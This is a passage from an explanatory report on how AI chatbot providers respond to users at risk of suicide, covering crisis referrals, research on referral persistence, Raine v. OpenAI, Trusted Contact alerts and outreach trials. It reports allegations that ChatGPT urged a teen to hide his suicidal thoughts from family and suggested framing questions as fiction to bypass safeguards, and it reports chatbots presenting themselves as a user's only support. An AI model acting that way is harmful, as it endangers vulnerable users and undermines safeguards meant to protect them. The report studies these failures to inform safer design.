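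Gradual change might give users time to adapt. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum post about Poonsiriwong and colleagues' paper, describes their proposal for "sunset modes" that phase a companion out. Their prototypes include a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan the user knows about from the start. These are ideas for designers to discuss, and there is no evidence yet that they reduce grief. A gradual ending could prolong distress if the user watches for signs of decline each day, and it is unsuitable for behaviour that is dangerous now.

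Carrying memory over to the new model or persona would spare users from starting again, and a chat export lets them keep something of the relationship. Transition support was associated with less loneliness, but Do and colleagues grouped exports with refunds, legacy access and other help, so their results don't show which measure mattered. Preserving memory can also make it harder for people to move on. One user in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study repeatedly loaded archived conversations into a chatbot to revive a companion, knew that it would fail again, and described the cycle as an addiction. For a user with delusions, it may be better to keep practical facts and safety information but not the delusional story.

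Giving users a choice addresses a complaint made in both the GPT-4o and routing protests. De Freitas and colleagues expected that the option to restore a companion would ease mourning, because users would no longer feel they had lost the original. But the option may have a drawback, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a loss was reversible often kept trying to fix it, whereas those who considered it final tended to reflect and move on. Endings that users chose themselves seemed to bring more closure, but not always. One married man deleted his companion because it was taking over his life, and felt empty afterwards.

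A provider should offer choices it can honour without restoring the danger. A flagged user could choose whether the safer model keeps the companion's name and style, or whether to save the chat before a character is withdrawn. If the old persona will not return, the provider should say so clearly. If the switch is temporary, the user should be able to switch back once the immediate risk has passed, unless the persona itself was causing the harm.

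## Referral to crisis services

A crisis referral directs the user to a helpline, an emergency service or other outside help. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all make such referrals. A referral works only if the user notices it, decides to use it, reaches someone and is safer as a result, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### Replies, banners and buttons

The simplest referral is a sentence in the chatbot's reply. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to suggest 988 to users in the United States, Samaritans to users in Britain, and findahelpline.com, an online directory, to users elsewhere. This kind of referral depends on the model that is holding the conversation, which may fail to give it in a long exchange.

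A banner can direct users to crisis services even if the model misses the danger. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier on Claude.ai that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and when it finds them, triggers a banner with ways to reach a trained person. The helplines come from ThroughLine, whose verified network covers more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner may also offer a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make one's surroundings safer. The user writes it in about five minutes on the website of Koko, a non-profit, without opening an account.

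Users can dismiss the banner, which then does not reappear for about two hours. This spares someone writing a novel about suicide from constant interruptions. But a user might dismiss it after expressing passive suicidal thoughts and state an intention to die half an hour later. Anthropic mentions no exception for that case, so the user may depend on what Claude itself writes.

ChatGPT also shows small notices, headed "Help is available" or "Just checking in", when OpenAI's systems detect possible distress. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that the trigger can be what the user types or a page they are viewing in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. OpenAI also uses ThroughLine to find local helplines, which users can message with one click. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passes the conversation to the helpline, so the user has to explain their situation again.

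Google has made Gemini's connection to crisis services more prominent. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, describe a "one-touch" panel that lets a user in a possible suicidal crisis call, text or chat with a helpline, or visit its website. Once the panel has appeared, the option to seek help stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google announced the change while it and OpenAI faced lawsuits over their chatbots (KQED, *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*).

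None of the three companies says in these descriptions how many users go on to contact a helpline. The best evidence on that comes from search engines and online mental health services.

### From seeing a notice to making contact

Search engines have shown helpline notices above the results of suicide-related searches since about 2010. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) compared Google, which showed notices in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan, with Bing, which showed them only in the United States and Britain. It found no significant difference in how often people later searched for suicide methods or for help. People who clicked on a notice were about as likely to search for suicide again as those who did not (38.6% and 40.1%).

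The notices therefore did no visible harm, and any benefit to later searches was small. But the study could not detect the most important outcome, whether people called the number on the screen, because search records do not include phone calls. Yom-Tov also worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing.

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with an advertisement that led American searchers to a page with the national helpline number. Google displayed it 16,505 times, which produced 664 clicks and 101 calls, or about six calls per thousand displays. One person could see it several times, and some searchers may have been students or worried relatives, so the rate among people in danger could be quite different.

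A second campaign, in Australia, suggests that the people who most need help may be harder to reach. People whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts clicked on 3.5% of the advertisements, compared with 5.1% for searches about related troubles such as debt and 6.3% for searches that asked for help. "Help negation" is psychologists' term for the tendency of suicidal people to refuse or avoid help. Onie and colleagues also mention "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything on a page that looks like a banner. This habit could limit Claude's version too.

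There is little direct evidence from social media. The closest is a randomised trial on Koko, which in 2017 ran a peer-support service through messaging apps such as Facebook Messenger. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes the trial, which included 1,580 users whose posts had triggered a crisis flag. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The service then asked 775 of them how likely they were to use the list, while the 805 in the control group carried on as usual.

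Only 21.8% of those asked answered "very likely". The rest could open a menu of common reasons for not calling and read a short reply to each. For instance, users who feared that a helpline would send the police learned that this happened in fewer than 1% of cases. Each reply also said that the worry was reasonable and that other users had shared it.

Among people who answered a follow-up about half a day later, 48.9% of the exercise group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is one extra person for every 11 offered the exercise. However, only 41.3% of participants answered. If none of the others used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23.

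The trial relied on users' own reports, which may be unreliable. Some users had initially told Koko they were not in crisis, yet 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some really had been in crisis. Some may also have said yes without contacting anyone. Morris was a co-founder of Koko, which gave him an interest in the result.

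A later Dutch trial, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), adapted the exercise for visitors to a national helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but did not expect to call. It randomly assigned 1,222 people to receive either a message about their particular reason for not calling or the usual general advice, and recorded whether they then followed the link to the helpline. Among those who finished, 33.1% of people given the tailored message followed the link, compared with 35.7% of those given general advice, which is not a significant difference. The tailored message did slightly increase how likely people said they were to call later.

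A difference in design may explain the two trials' results. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. In the Koko trial, only the exercise group got any questions about using the services, and Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that asking these questions could itself have caused the effect. If so, both groups in the Dutch trial would have received the useful part. A chatbot can easily ask about a user's reasons, and this is worth testing, but the evidence that it leads to more contact with helplines is mixed.

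### Whether crisis lines help

Most people who reach a crisis line say it helped. Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called the American line in 2020 or 2021 for *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025). Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026), two-thirds had worked with the counsellor on a plan for future suicidal thoughts.

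These percentages probably overstate the service's benefit. Counsellors invited callers to take part only at the end of the call, so anyone who hung up in frustration was left out, as were callers who needed emergency services. Of the 1,169 people the counsellors approached, 900 agreed to be contacted. The study had no comparison group, and callers cannot know for certain what they would have done without the call.

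Text and chat matter more than calls for chatbot users, many of whom would rather type than speak. Gould and colleagues summarise earlier surveys of these services, whose results are positive but less striking. Nearly 90% of people who texted Crisis Text Line, a separate American service, found the conversation helpful, and nearly half of the suicidal texters felt less suicidal by the end. Among suicidal users of the Lifeline's chat service, two-thirds found it helpful and nearly half felt less suicidal.

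The relief may not last. In an older study of callers, 43.2% had suicidal thoughts again in the weeks after the call. Many callers also do not get longer-term treatment. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which 44% of the suicidal or distressed callers whom the Lifeline referred to mental health care used it.

Studies disagree about whether crisis lines reduce suicides. The US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline adopted the short number 988 in July 2022. HealthDay's *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds* (2026) describes a *JAMA* study which found that, from then until the end of 2024, there were about 11% fewer suicides among people aged 15 to 34 than past trends predicted, a difference of 4,372 deaths. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* reported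 that the gap was larger in the ten states where calls had increased most. But AJMC (2026) noted that those states may have started other mental health programmes at the same time.

*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) found no such benefit. The rollout improved answer rates in states that had previously lacked capacity, but deaths there did not detectably fall, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-term reduction. This comparison is better evidence of what extra capacity achieves, because the *JAMA* forecast cannot separate the effect of 988 from that of anything else that changed after July 2022. Neither study shows whether a call helps the person who makes it, because both examine the expansion of an existing line.

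The help a referred user gets can also depend on how a service routes contacts and whether it is still running. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 988 generally routed calls by the caller's approximate location but texts and chats by area code or postcode. A student who has kept a phone number from another state might therefore text a distant centre. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* notes that counsellors in the same state are more likely to know local services. 988 also recently lost its specialised support for LGBTQ+ young people, who had made up about 10% of its contacts. A chatbot that relies on old training data could still recommend that support, so a regularly updated directory is safer.

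### What chatbots do when the user refuses

Many people turn down a referral, so the chatbot's next reply matters. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026.

Each conversation began with one of 15 messages adapted from the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a clinical scale that grades suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Five expressed passive ideation, five active ideation and five intent. Each chatbot received every message ten times. When a chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user kept refusing until the chatbot sent a reply without a referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten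 lines about medieval history, to test whether the chatbot would bring up the referral again unprompted.

The chatbots made a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations it came in the first reply. The companion apps tested by Liao and colleagues did far worse. But the chatbots differed widely in what they did after the user first refused. Nepal and colleagues measured persistence as the number of refusals through which a chatbot kept recommending outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent, with an average of 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the least, with 0.01. Eight chatbots dropped the referral after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

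The table lists the chatbots from most to least persistent. The first two columns of figures are shares of conversations, and the last two are shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Urged outside help | Asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% |
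| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 96.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.3% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 78.7% | 89.5% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 78.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 82.6% | 97.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 13.3% | 66.0% | 80.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 4.7% | 43.9% | 50.3% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 43.1% | 98.4% |
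| Kimi K3 | 0.7% | 8.0% | 38.7% | 87.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 28.5% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 20.4% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 35.3% | 12.2% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 58.7% | 13.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% |

Severity made less difference to persistence than the choice of chatbot. Persistence averaged 3.01 refusals after passive ideation, 3.30 after active ideation and 4.27 after intent. Severity had a larger effect on whether chatbots returned to the referral after the change of subject, which they did in 40.0% of conversations that began with passive ideation and 68.4% of those that began with intent. After adjusting for differences between chatbots, the odds of returning to it were about ten times as high for intent as for passive ideation.

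Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots and found that the newer version was less persistent in every pair. Persistence roughly halved in the two OpenAI pairs, fell slightly in Gemini Flash and stayed close to zero in the two Claude pairs.

Very few chatbots tried to find out why the user was refusing help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. The Koko exercise was built around this question, and persuading people to accept help is also a central part of gatekeeper training.

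### Why persistence is not a measure of quality

The persistence count stops at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that stops recommending help and later resumes scores the same as one that never recommends it again. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral after one refusal, but it asked about the user's safety in every reply at that stage and recommended help again in 76.0% of conversations after the change of subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever stopped recommending help but asked about safety in only 2.0% of its replies. Repeating the same advice may do little for a user who has already refused it nine times.

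Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), so low persistence is not a sign of quality either. In one case, a user who might have been suicidal refused the referral, and Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply also asked about the user's safety, but it made relying on Claude alone easier. The correlation is based on only 17 chatbots, several of which come from the same company.

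Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. A chatbot can reasonably wait a few replies before repeating a referral when a user has expressed passive ideation and is answering questions about their safety. If a user has said they will kill themselves today, it should keep recommending help even if they politely decline.

The results may also differ from what people see in the apps. Nepal and colleagues sent messages directly to the models through an application programming interface (API), without a system prompt, which is a set of background instructions from the company. Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to give guidance on sensitive conversations. The API test also excluded banners and buttons, so a Gemini user could stop getting referrals in the replies and still see the helpline panel on the screen.

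Common Sense Media (2026) got a different result when it tested Claude's app and website with accounts that represented teenagers. It found that Claude shows crisis resources and "holds firm" when testers push back or try to change the subject. The two tests used different scripts and may have used different versions of Claude, so the app's extra safeguards may not explain the difference. Even so, the different results mean that the API scores cannot replace a test of the app.

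The audit has other limits. The user refused in the same words every time, whereas a real person might explain, soften or change their mind. Only one researcher checked the AI judge's coding, on a sample of 100 replies. The persistence scores are more reliable, because two AI judges agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a reply contained a referral.

### When a referral feels like a rejection

Users often complain that a stock referral feels like being sent away. Someone who writes about severe distress gets a phone number and a sentence about professional help, much the same message everyone else gets. Some users in the study by Ajmani and colleagues turned to a chatbot because they feared being judged, and a stock referral does not address that fear.

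Better wording would start with what the user said. A chatbot could tell the user who would rather not wake up that losing a job and spending every evening alone sounds exhausting, then ask whether they are thinking of killing themselves. It could mention the helpline alongside the conversation, offer to keep talking while they text a counsellor, and ask what puts them off using it. Anthropic has described feeling heard as critical to stabilising a crisis. Gould and colleagues found that callers who felt a stronger connection with their counsellor were more likely to say that the call had helped, though both ratings came from the same callers.

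A reply can also address the user's reason for refusing. The table lists the reasons reluctant Koko users chose most often, with possible answers based on Koko's approach and on what helplines offer.

| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share who chose it | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53.1% | Suggest a text or chat line, and carry on talking in the meantime |
| "Don't want police called" | 42.5% | Explain that this is rare and that counsellors usually try to work with the caller first |
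| "Thoughts too intense" | 30.7% | Say that counsellors are trained to talk about suicide |
| "Don't trust professionals" | 19.7% | Mention that trained volunteers staff some lines, or help choose a friend to contact |
| "Don't have a phone" | 13.7% | Give a link to a web chat |

The chatbot should not promise that a helpline will never involve the police, because most lines make an exception for immediate danger. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for not contacting the helpline was that people did not think their problems were serious enough. A chatbot can truthfully tell them that helplines also take calls from people who are lonely or having a bad day. If the user does not know how to begin, it can offer a first sentence, such as OpenAI's suggestion, "I've never done this before. Can you help?"

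No published trial appears to have compared such wording with a stock referral among chatbot users. A provider could run one without withholding help by giving both groups the same helpline details, then recording how many people in each group open the link. The trial should also check whether users keep answering questions about their safety, since a more persuasive message could still annoy people who have already refused a referral.

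### Repeated referral in Raine v. OpenAI

Even well-worded referrals can fail repeatedly, and *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns what a provider owes the user when they do. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, the 16-year-old Californian whose months of conversation with ChatGPT Morrin and colleagues describe. The two sides give very different accounts of the transcripts, and the claims below are theirs, not a court's findings.

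The parents allege that ChatGPT gave Adam harmful information and encouraged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family. According to their complaint, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. They also allege that it showed him how to get around its safeguards by suggesting that it could answer if his questions were for a story. They say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

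OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards, partly by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. It also said he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his pleas for help. OpenAI argued that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either account against them.

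Both accounts could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still undermine that advice in other replies. A count of referrals would not show this, and neither does the persistence score.

Even if OpenAI's figure is right, the repeated referrals did not keep Adam safe. When a user has turned down several referrals, another identical one is less likely to work, so the provider has reason to try something different. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review and police reports only for threats to others, which left it few stronger responses to suicide risk than a referral. It has since added Trusted Contact, which works alongside helpline referrals.

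Repeated flags do not prove that a user is in danger, because a novelist or someone who often vents could also be flagged dozens of times. According to the complaint, OpenAI's system was more than 90% confident about only 23 of the 377 messages. A provider could therefore consider the pattern of flags as well as their number, for instance whether the user keeps refusing help on different days while their statements move from passive ideation towards intent. If that happens, the next step should not depend on the user calling a crisis line.

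## Bringing in another person

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her parents learned that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. She had not told them, her best friend or her therapist how much danger she was in, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

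In a human handoff, the provider brings another person into the case. There are four main kinds, and each person can do different things:

- An internal reviewer works for the provider and can read the conversation. ChatGPT's reviewers decide whether to alert someone else.
- A live counsellor can talk to the user, ask about immediate danger and help make a plan. ChatGPT users have to contact a helpline themselves.
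- A relative or friend may be able to visit, stay the night or drive the user to a clinic, but usually has no training.
- Emergency responders can go to someone who does not answer the phone and, in some circumstances, take them to hospital against their will.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to reach a human trained in assessing suicide risk. A friend without that training is not enough, but may help the user reach someone who has it.

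### Trusted Contact step by step

The steps below combine OpenAI's May 2026 launch post for Trusted Contact with a later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

1. **Nomination.** The user chooses one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives that person's email address. A phone number is optional, but OpenAI strongly recommends adding one.
2. **Acceptance.** The contact receives an invitation that explains the role and has one week to accept. If they decline or do not answer, OpenAI tells the user, who can choose someone else. The contact does not need a ChatGPT account.
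3. **Automated flag.** Monitoring software looks for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. **Warning to the user.** ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. **Human review.** A small team of specially trained people assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
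6. **Alert.** If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

The warning is the fairest part of this design because users learn beforehand that someone may be contacted and can speak to that person in their own words. It also gives users who do not want help some time to avoid it. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI does not say whether removing the contact after the warning stops the alert.

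OpenAI's descriptions differ on what triggers an alert. The launch post refers to self-harm, while the help page refers to suicide. If the help page's wording is exact, a user who injures themselves without wanting to die may not trigger an alert.

The contact receives very little information. The sample alert doesn't show whether the user wished they would not wake up or described a plan for tonight. This protects the user's privacy, but it leaves the contact to work out how urgent the situation is. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to find a private moment, ask the user directly about suicide and offer to call a helpline together. If they can't reach the user, it advises them to try another way and consider asking another trusted person to check. If the danger seems immediate, it tells them to call emergency services.

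An alert could also indicate how urgent the case is without revealing the conversation. For example, reviewers could mark it "check in today" or "try to reach them now". But if reviewers underestimated the urgency, the contact might wait too long.

### Alerts to parents

Parents receive alerts only if their account is linked to their teenager's. Either can send the invitation to link accounts, and the other has to accept it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how the alerts now work.

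| | Trusted Contact | Parental alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Adults with personal accounts who have nominated someone | Teenagers with a linked account |
| What can trigger it | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern | A serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or closure of the account over conversations about violence |
| Human review | Before every alert | Before alerts about self-harm or eating; the process may differ for account closures |
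| Warning to the user first | Yes | OpenAI's guide mentions none |
| What the recipient learns | The general reason, with advice on how to help | The type of concern, with support resources where available |
| Who can end the arrangement | The user or the contact | The teenager or the parent; the parent learns if the teenager unlinks |

Neither kind of alert includes a transcript. Parental alerts cover more kinds of risk and are on by default once the accounts are linked. They give less control to the teenager, who may not know an alert is coming.

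Parental alerts may arrive too late for an immediate crisis. When OpenAI introduced them in September 2025, it expected them to reach parents hours after a flag, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. The article also reported that OpenAI might contact the police if it judged a child to be in danger and could not reach the parents. The month before the alerts were introduced, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

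The parental alerts end when ChatGPT moves the teenager's account to the adult version. OpenAI notifies both the teenager and the parent, but the user has to set up Trusted Contact separately. Someone who turns 18 and leaves home for university could lose this protection just as their parents start seeing them less often.

### How hard the feature is to find

NPR looked for Trusted Contact in September 2026 and found little advertising for it in ChatGPT. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during set-up.

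When the colleague asked ChatGPT's voice assistant about the feature, it suggested she might be thinking of another app, then corrected itself after the reporter insisted. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress.

A few people ran this test informally, and other users may have seen a prompt. But it shows that a new user can finish signing up without learning that the feature exists. Wilcox told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before they are in an emergency.

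Some people with experience of suicidal thoughts want this kind of feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads a suicide prevention non-profit, held focus groups with members of its peer support groups. They liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. She found the set-up simple but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset.

Members of a support group have already told other people about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who have never told anyone may be more reluctant to sign up. Seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden. Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her, so she might not have nominated anyone even if the feature had existed.

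OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It does not appear to have published how many users have a confirmed contact, how many alerts it has sent, how often it meets its one-hour target or what happened to users afterwards. Lockman wants to see research on the feature's impact before she believes it saves lives.

### How coverage shrinks

Even if every part of Trusted Contact works reasonably well, it may reach only a small share of people in danger. A user has to have a confirmed contact, the system has to flag the conversation, reviewers have to agree that it is serious, and the contact has to respond in time. The share of people who get help is the product of these four shares:

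coverage = enrolled × detected × confirmed × contact responds

The table starts with 1,000 adults in real danger. The percentages are invented, and each applies only to the people who made it through the previous step.

| Step | Share who get through | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in danger | | 1,000 |
| Have a confirmed contact | 10% | 100 |
| The system flags the conversation | 60% | 60 |
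| Reviewers confirm the concern | 80% | 48 |
| The contact responds in time | 50% | 24 |

With these inputs, the feature brings help to 2.4% of the people who need it. Perfect detection would raise that to only 4%. Even if every step after enrolment worked perfectly, the figure would be only 10%, because nobody without a contact can benefit. Doubling enrolment would raise it from 2.4% to 4.8%, which is a good reason to mention the feature when people sign up.

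Enrolment also affects the reviewers' workload. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, about 1.35 million users a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 10% of them had a contact and the system flagged 60% of those, reviewers would receive 81,000 cases a week, or about 480 an hour. At ten minutes per case, 80 reviewers would have to be on duty day and night. This excludes false positives, which reviewers also have to read to make alerts more likely to be right. OpenAI describes its team as small, so the real caseload is presumably much lower, either because few people have enrolled or because the system flags only the most serious conversations.

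### Therabot and supervised conversations

Therabot, an experimental therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, shows what a provider can do when staff monitor conversations. Its lead developer, the clinical psychologist Nick Jacobson, described its crisis procedure to Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*.

Software classifies messages by the kind and level of risk, and distinguishes a clear intention to die soon from thoughts of death without any intention to act. It also checks for self-harm, violence, substance use and dangerous eating behaviour. When a message triggers a crisis alert, a red button flashes in the app and directs the user to call 911 or 988, or to text a crisis line. At the same time, the system pages members of the research team, who review the message and contact the user.

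Therabot keeps talking with the user throughout a crisis. Its developers trained it to respond because someone willing to talk to a chatbot may refuse every other kind of help, and Jacobson did not want to take away the one resource that person would accept.

Therabot's staff contact the user directly, whereas ChatGPT's reviewers decide whether to notify someone else. A staff member who calls can ask what the user meant and correct a false alarm without telling a relative. Direct contact also does not require the user to have someone to nominate, which matters for people who turned to a chatbot because they had nobody.

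This procedure was part of a clinical trial in which researchers monitored every message in near real time, whether or not the software had flagged it. Jacobson said that symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell much more among people with access to Therabot than among those on a waiting list. But he was describing his own product, and the comparison does not show how much the crisis procedure contributed or whether the chatbot would be safe with less supervision.

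The research team plans to rely more on software in later trials, because people cannot read every message on a large service. A company with millions of users could still offer a smaller group, such as people with several serious flags, the chance to talk to staff. It would need these users' phone numbers and consent, as well as clinically trained staff.

### What contact from another person can achieve

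The closest clinical evidence comes from services that stay in touch with patients after a suicidal crisis. In an American trial published in 2001, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom studied 843 people who had been in hospital for depression or a suicidal crisis and had refused further treatment. They sent half the patients short, caring letters over five years. Significantly fewer people in that group died by suicide in the first two years.

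The World Health Organization organised a larger trial, published in 2008, with 1,867 people who had attempted suicide in five low- and middle-income countries. One group had an hour-long information session and then nine follow-up calls or visits over 18 months. In that group, 0.2% died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who received usual care. Other trials of letters, postcards and calls have had mixed results.

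In both trials, professionals already knew who the patients were and contacted them repeatedly. ChatGPT instead alerts an untrained friend and asks them to check in, and OpenAI may never learn whether they did. The trials therefore support continued contact more than a single alert. OpenAI's guidance encourages further contact by advising the friend to end the first conversation with a definite plan to talk again.

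A Norwegian gambling trial tested the effect of a company contacting its own customers. Norsk Tipping, the state-owned operator, picked people from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most money in the past year. Researchers matched them in groups of three by age, sex and losses, and randomly assigned one person in each group to a telephone call, one to a letter and one to no contact. Each condition had 1,003 people.

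*Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes the calls. Staff asked customers to guess how much they had won or lost that year and offered to tell them the real figure. They then used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing, and explained how to set limits or take a break. The average call lasted six minutes. The letters had much the same content.

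The main outcome was "theoretical loss", the amount a customer could expect to lose given their bets and the operator's margin. It is a better measure of behaviour than actual losses, which also depend on luck. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* reports the 12-week results, and *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports the 12-month results.

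| Group | Fall in theoretical loss over 12 weeks | Fall over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| No contact | 3% | 7% |

The effect of a six-minute call was still visible a year later, and more than 93% of participants remained customers. A company can apparently raise an uncomfortable subject without losing most of its customers.

The 12-month percentages make the calls look more effective than they were, because they cover only the 596 groups in which the call and the letter both reached the right person. Staff spoke to only 633 of the 1,003 people they were supposed to call. When Jonsson and colleagues included everyone, the call still did significantly better than no contact. The researchers could not see whether people gambled more elsewhere. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, a later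 Swedish study, notes that few studies have examined such calls and that the Norwegian findings need replication.

The trial is most relevant to emotional reliance. A provider could call a willing user, tell them how much time they had spent with a companion over the past year, and ask how they felt about it. A call seems more promising than another written message, but it would be far more expensive than a pop-up. The trial is much weaker evidence for how to respond to suicide risk, because the operator was reporting a known sum of money, while a chatbot provider would be guessing at someone's state of mind. Staff in the trial had customers' phone numbers but could speak to only 63% of them, so an alert to a friend will sometimes go unanswered too.

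### Police visits and involuntary admission

The most forceful handoff is a welfare check, in which police officers or other responders visit the user to see whether they are safe. It may be the only way to help a person who is alone and has stopped answering, but it can also bring armed officers to the door of someone who was only venting. Fear of a police visit already put some Koko users off contacting a crisis service.

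A police visit can also lead to involuntary admission, which means keeping someone in hospital against their will because they seem to be a danger to themselves or others. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied what happened to people after these admissions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

A worried relative there can call a public hotline, where an official decides whether the situation is serious enough. If it is, the police take the person to an emergency department, and a physician decides whether to admit them for up to five days. Police officers can start the process without asking the official, and they began 22.5% of the cases in the study. The data include the outcomes of those evaluations, but not how many police visits ended peacefully at the door, how often officers used force or how many lives the visits saved.

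It would be misleading simply to compare people who were admitted with people who were not, because physicians try to admit those in most danger. Emanuel and colleagues used the fact that some physicians admit far more patients than others. Each physician takes the next urgent case on the list, so it is largely a matter of chance whether a patient sees a cautious physician or a more lenient one. If patients of the cautious physicians do worse, the extra admissions are the likely reason. In simplified form:

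effect of admission = difference in outcomes between the two groups of patients ÷ difference in the share admitted

In an invented example, cautious physicians admit 90% of patients and lenient ones 65%, and the death rate is 0.25 percentage points higher among the cautious physicians' patients. Dividing this difference in death rates by the difference in admission rates (0.25) gives the effect of admission, a one-percentage-point increase in the death rate among patients whose admission depended on the physician.

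The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023. It estimated the effects over the next three months for patients whom some physicians would admit and others would send home.

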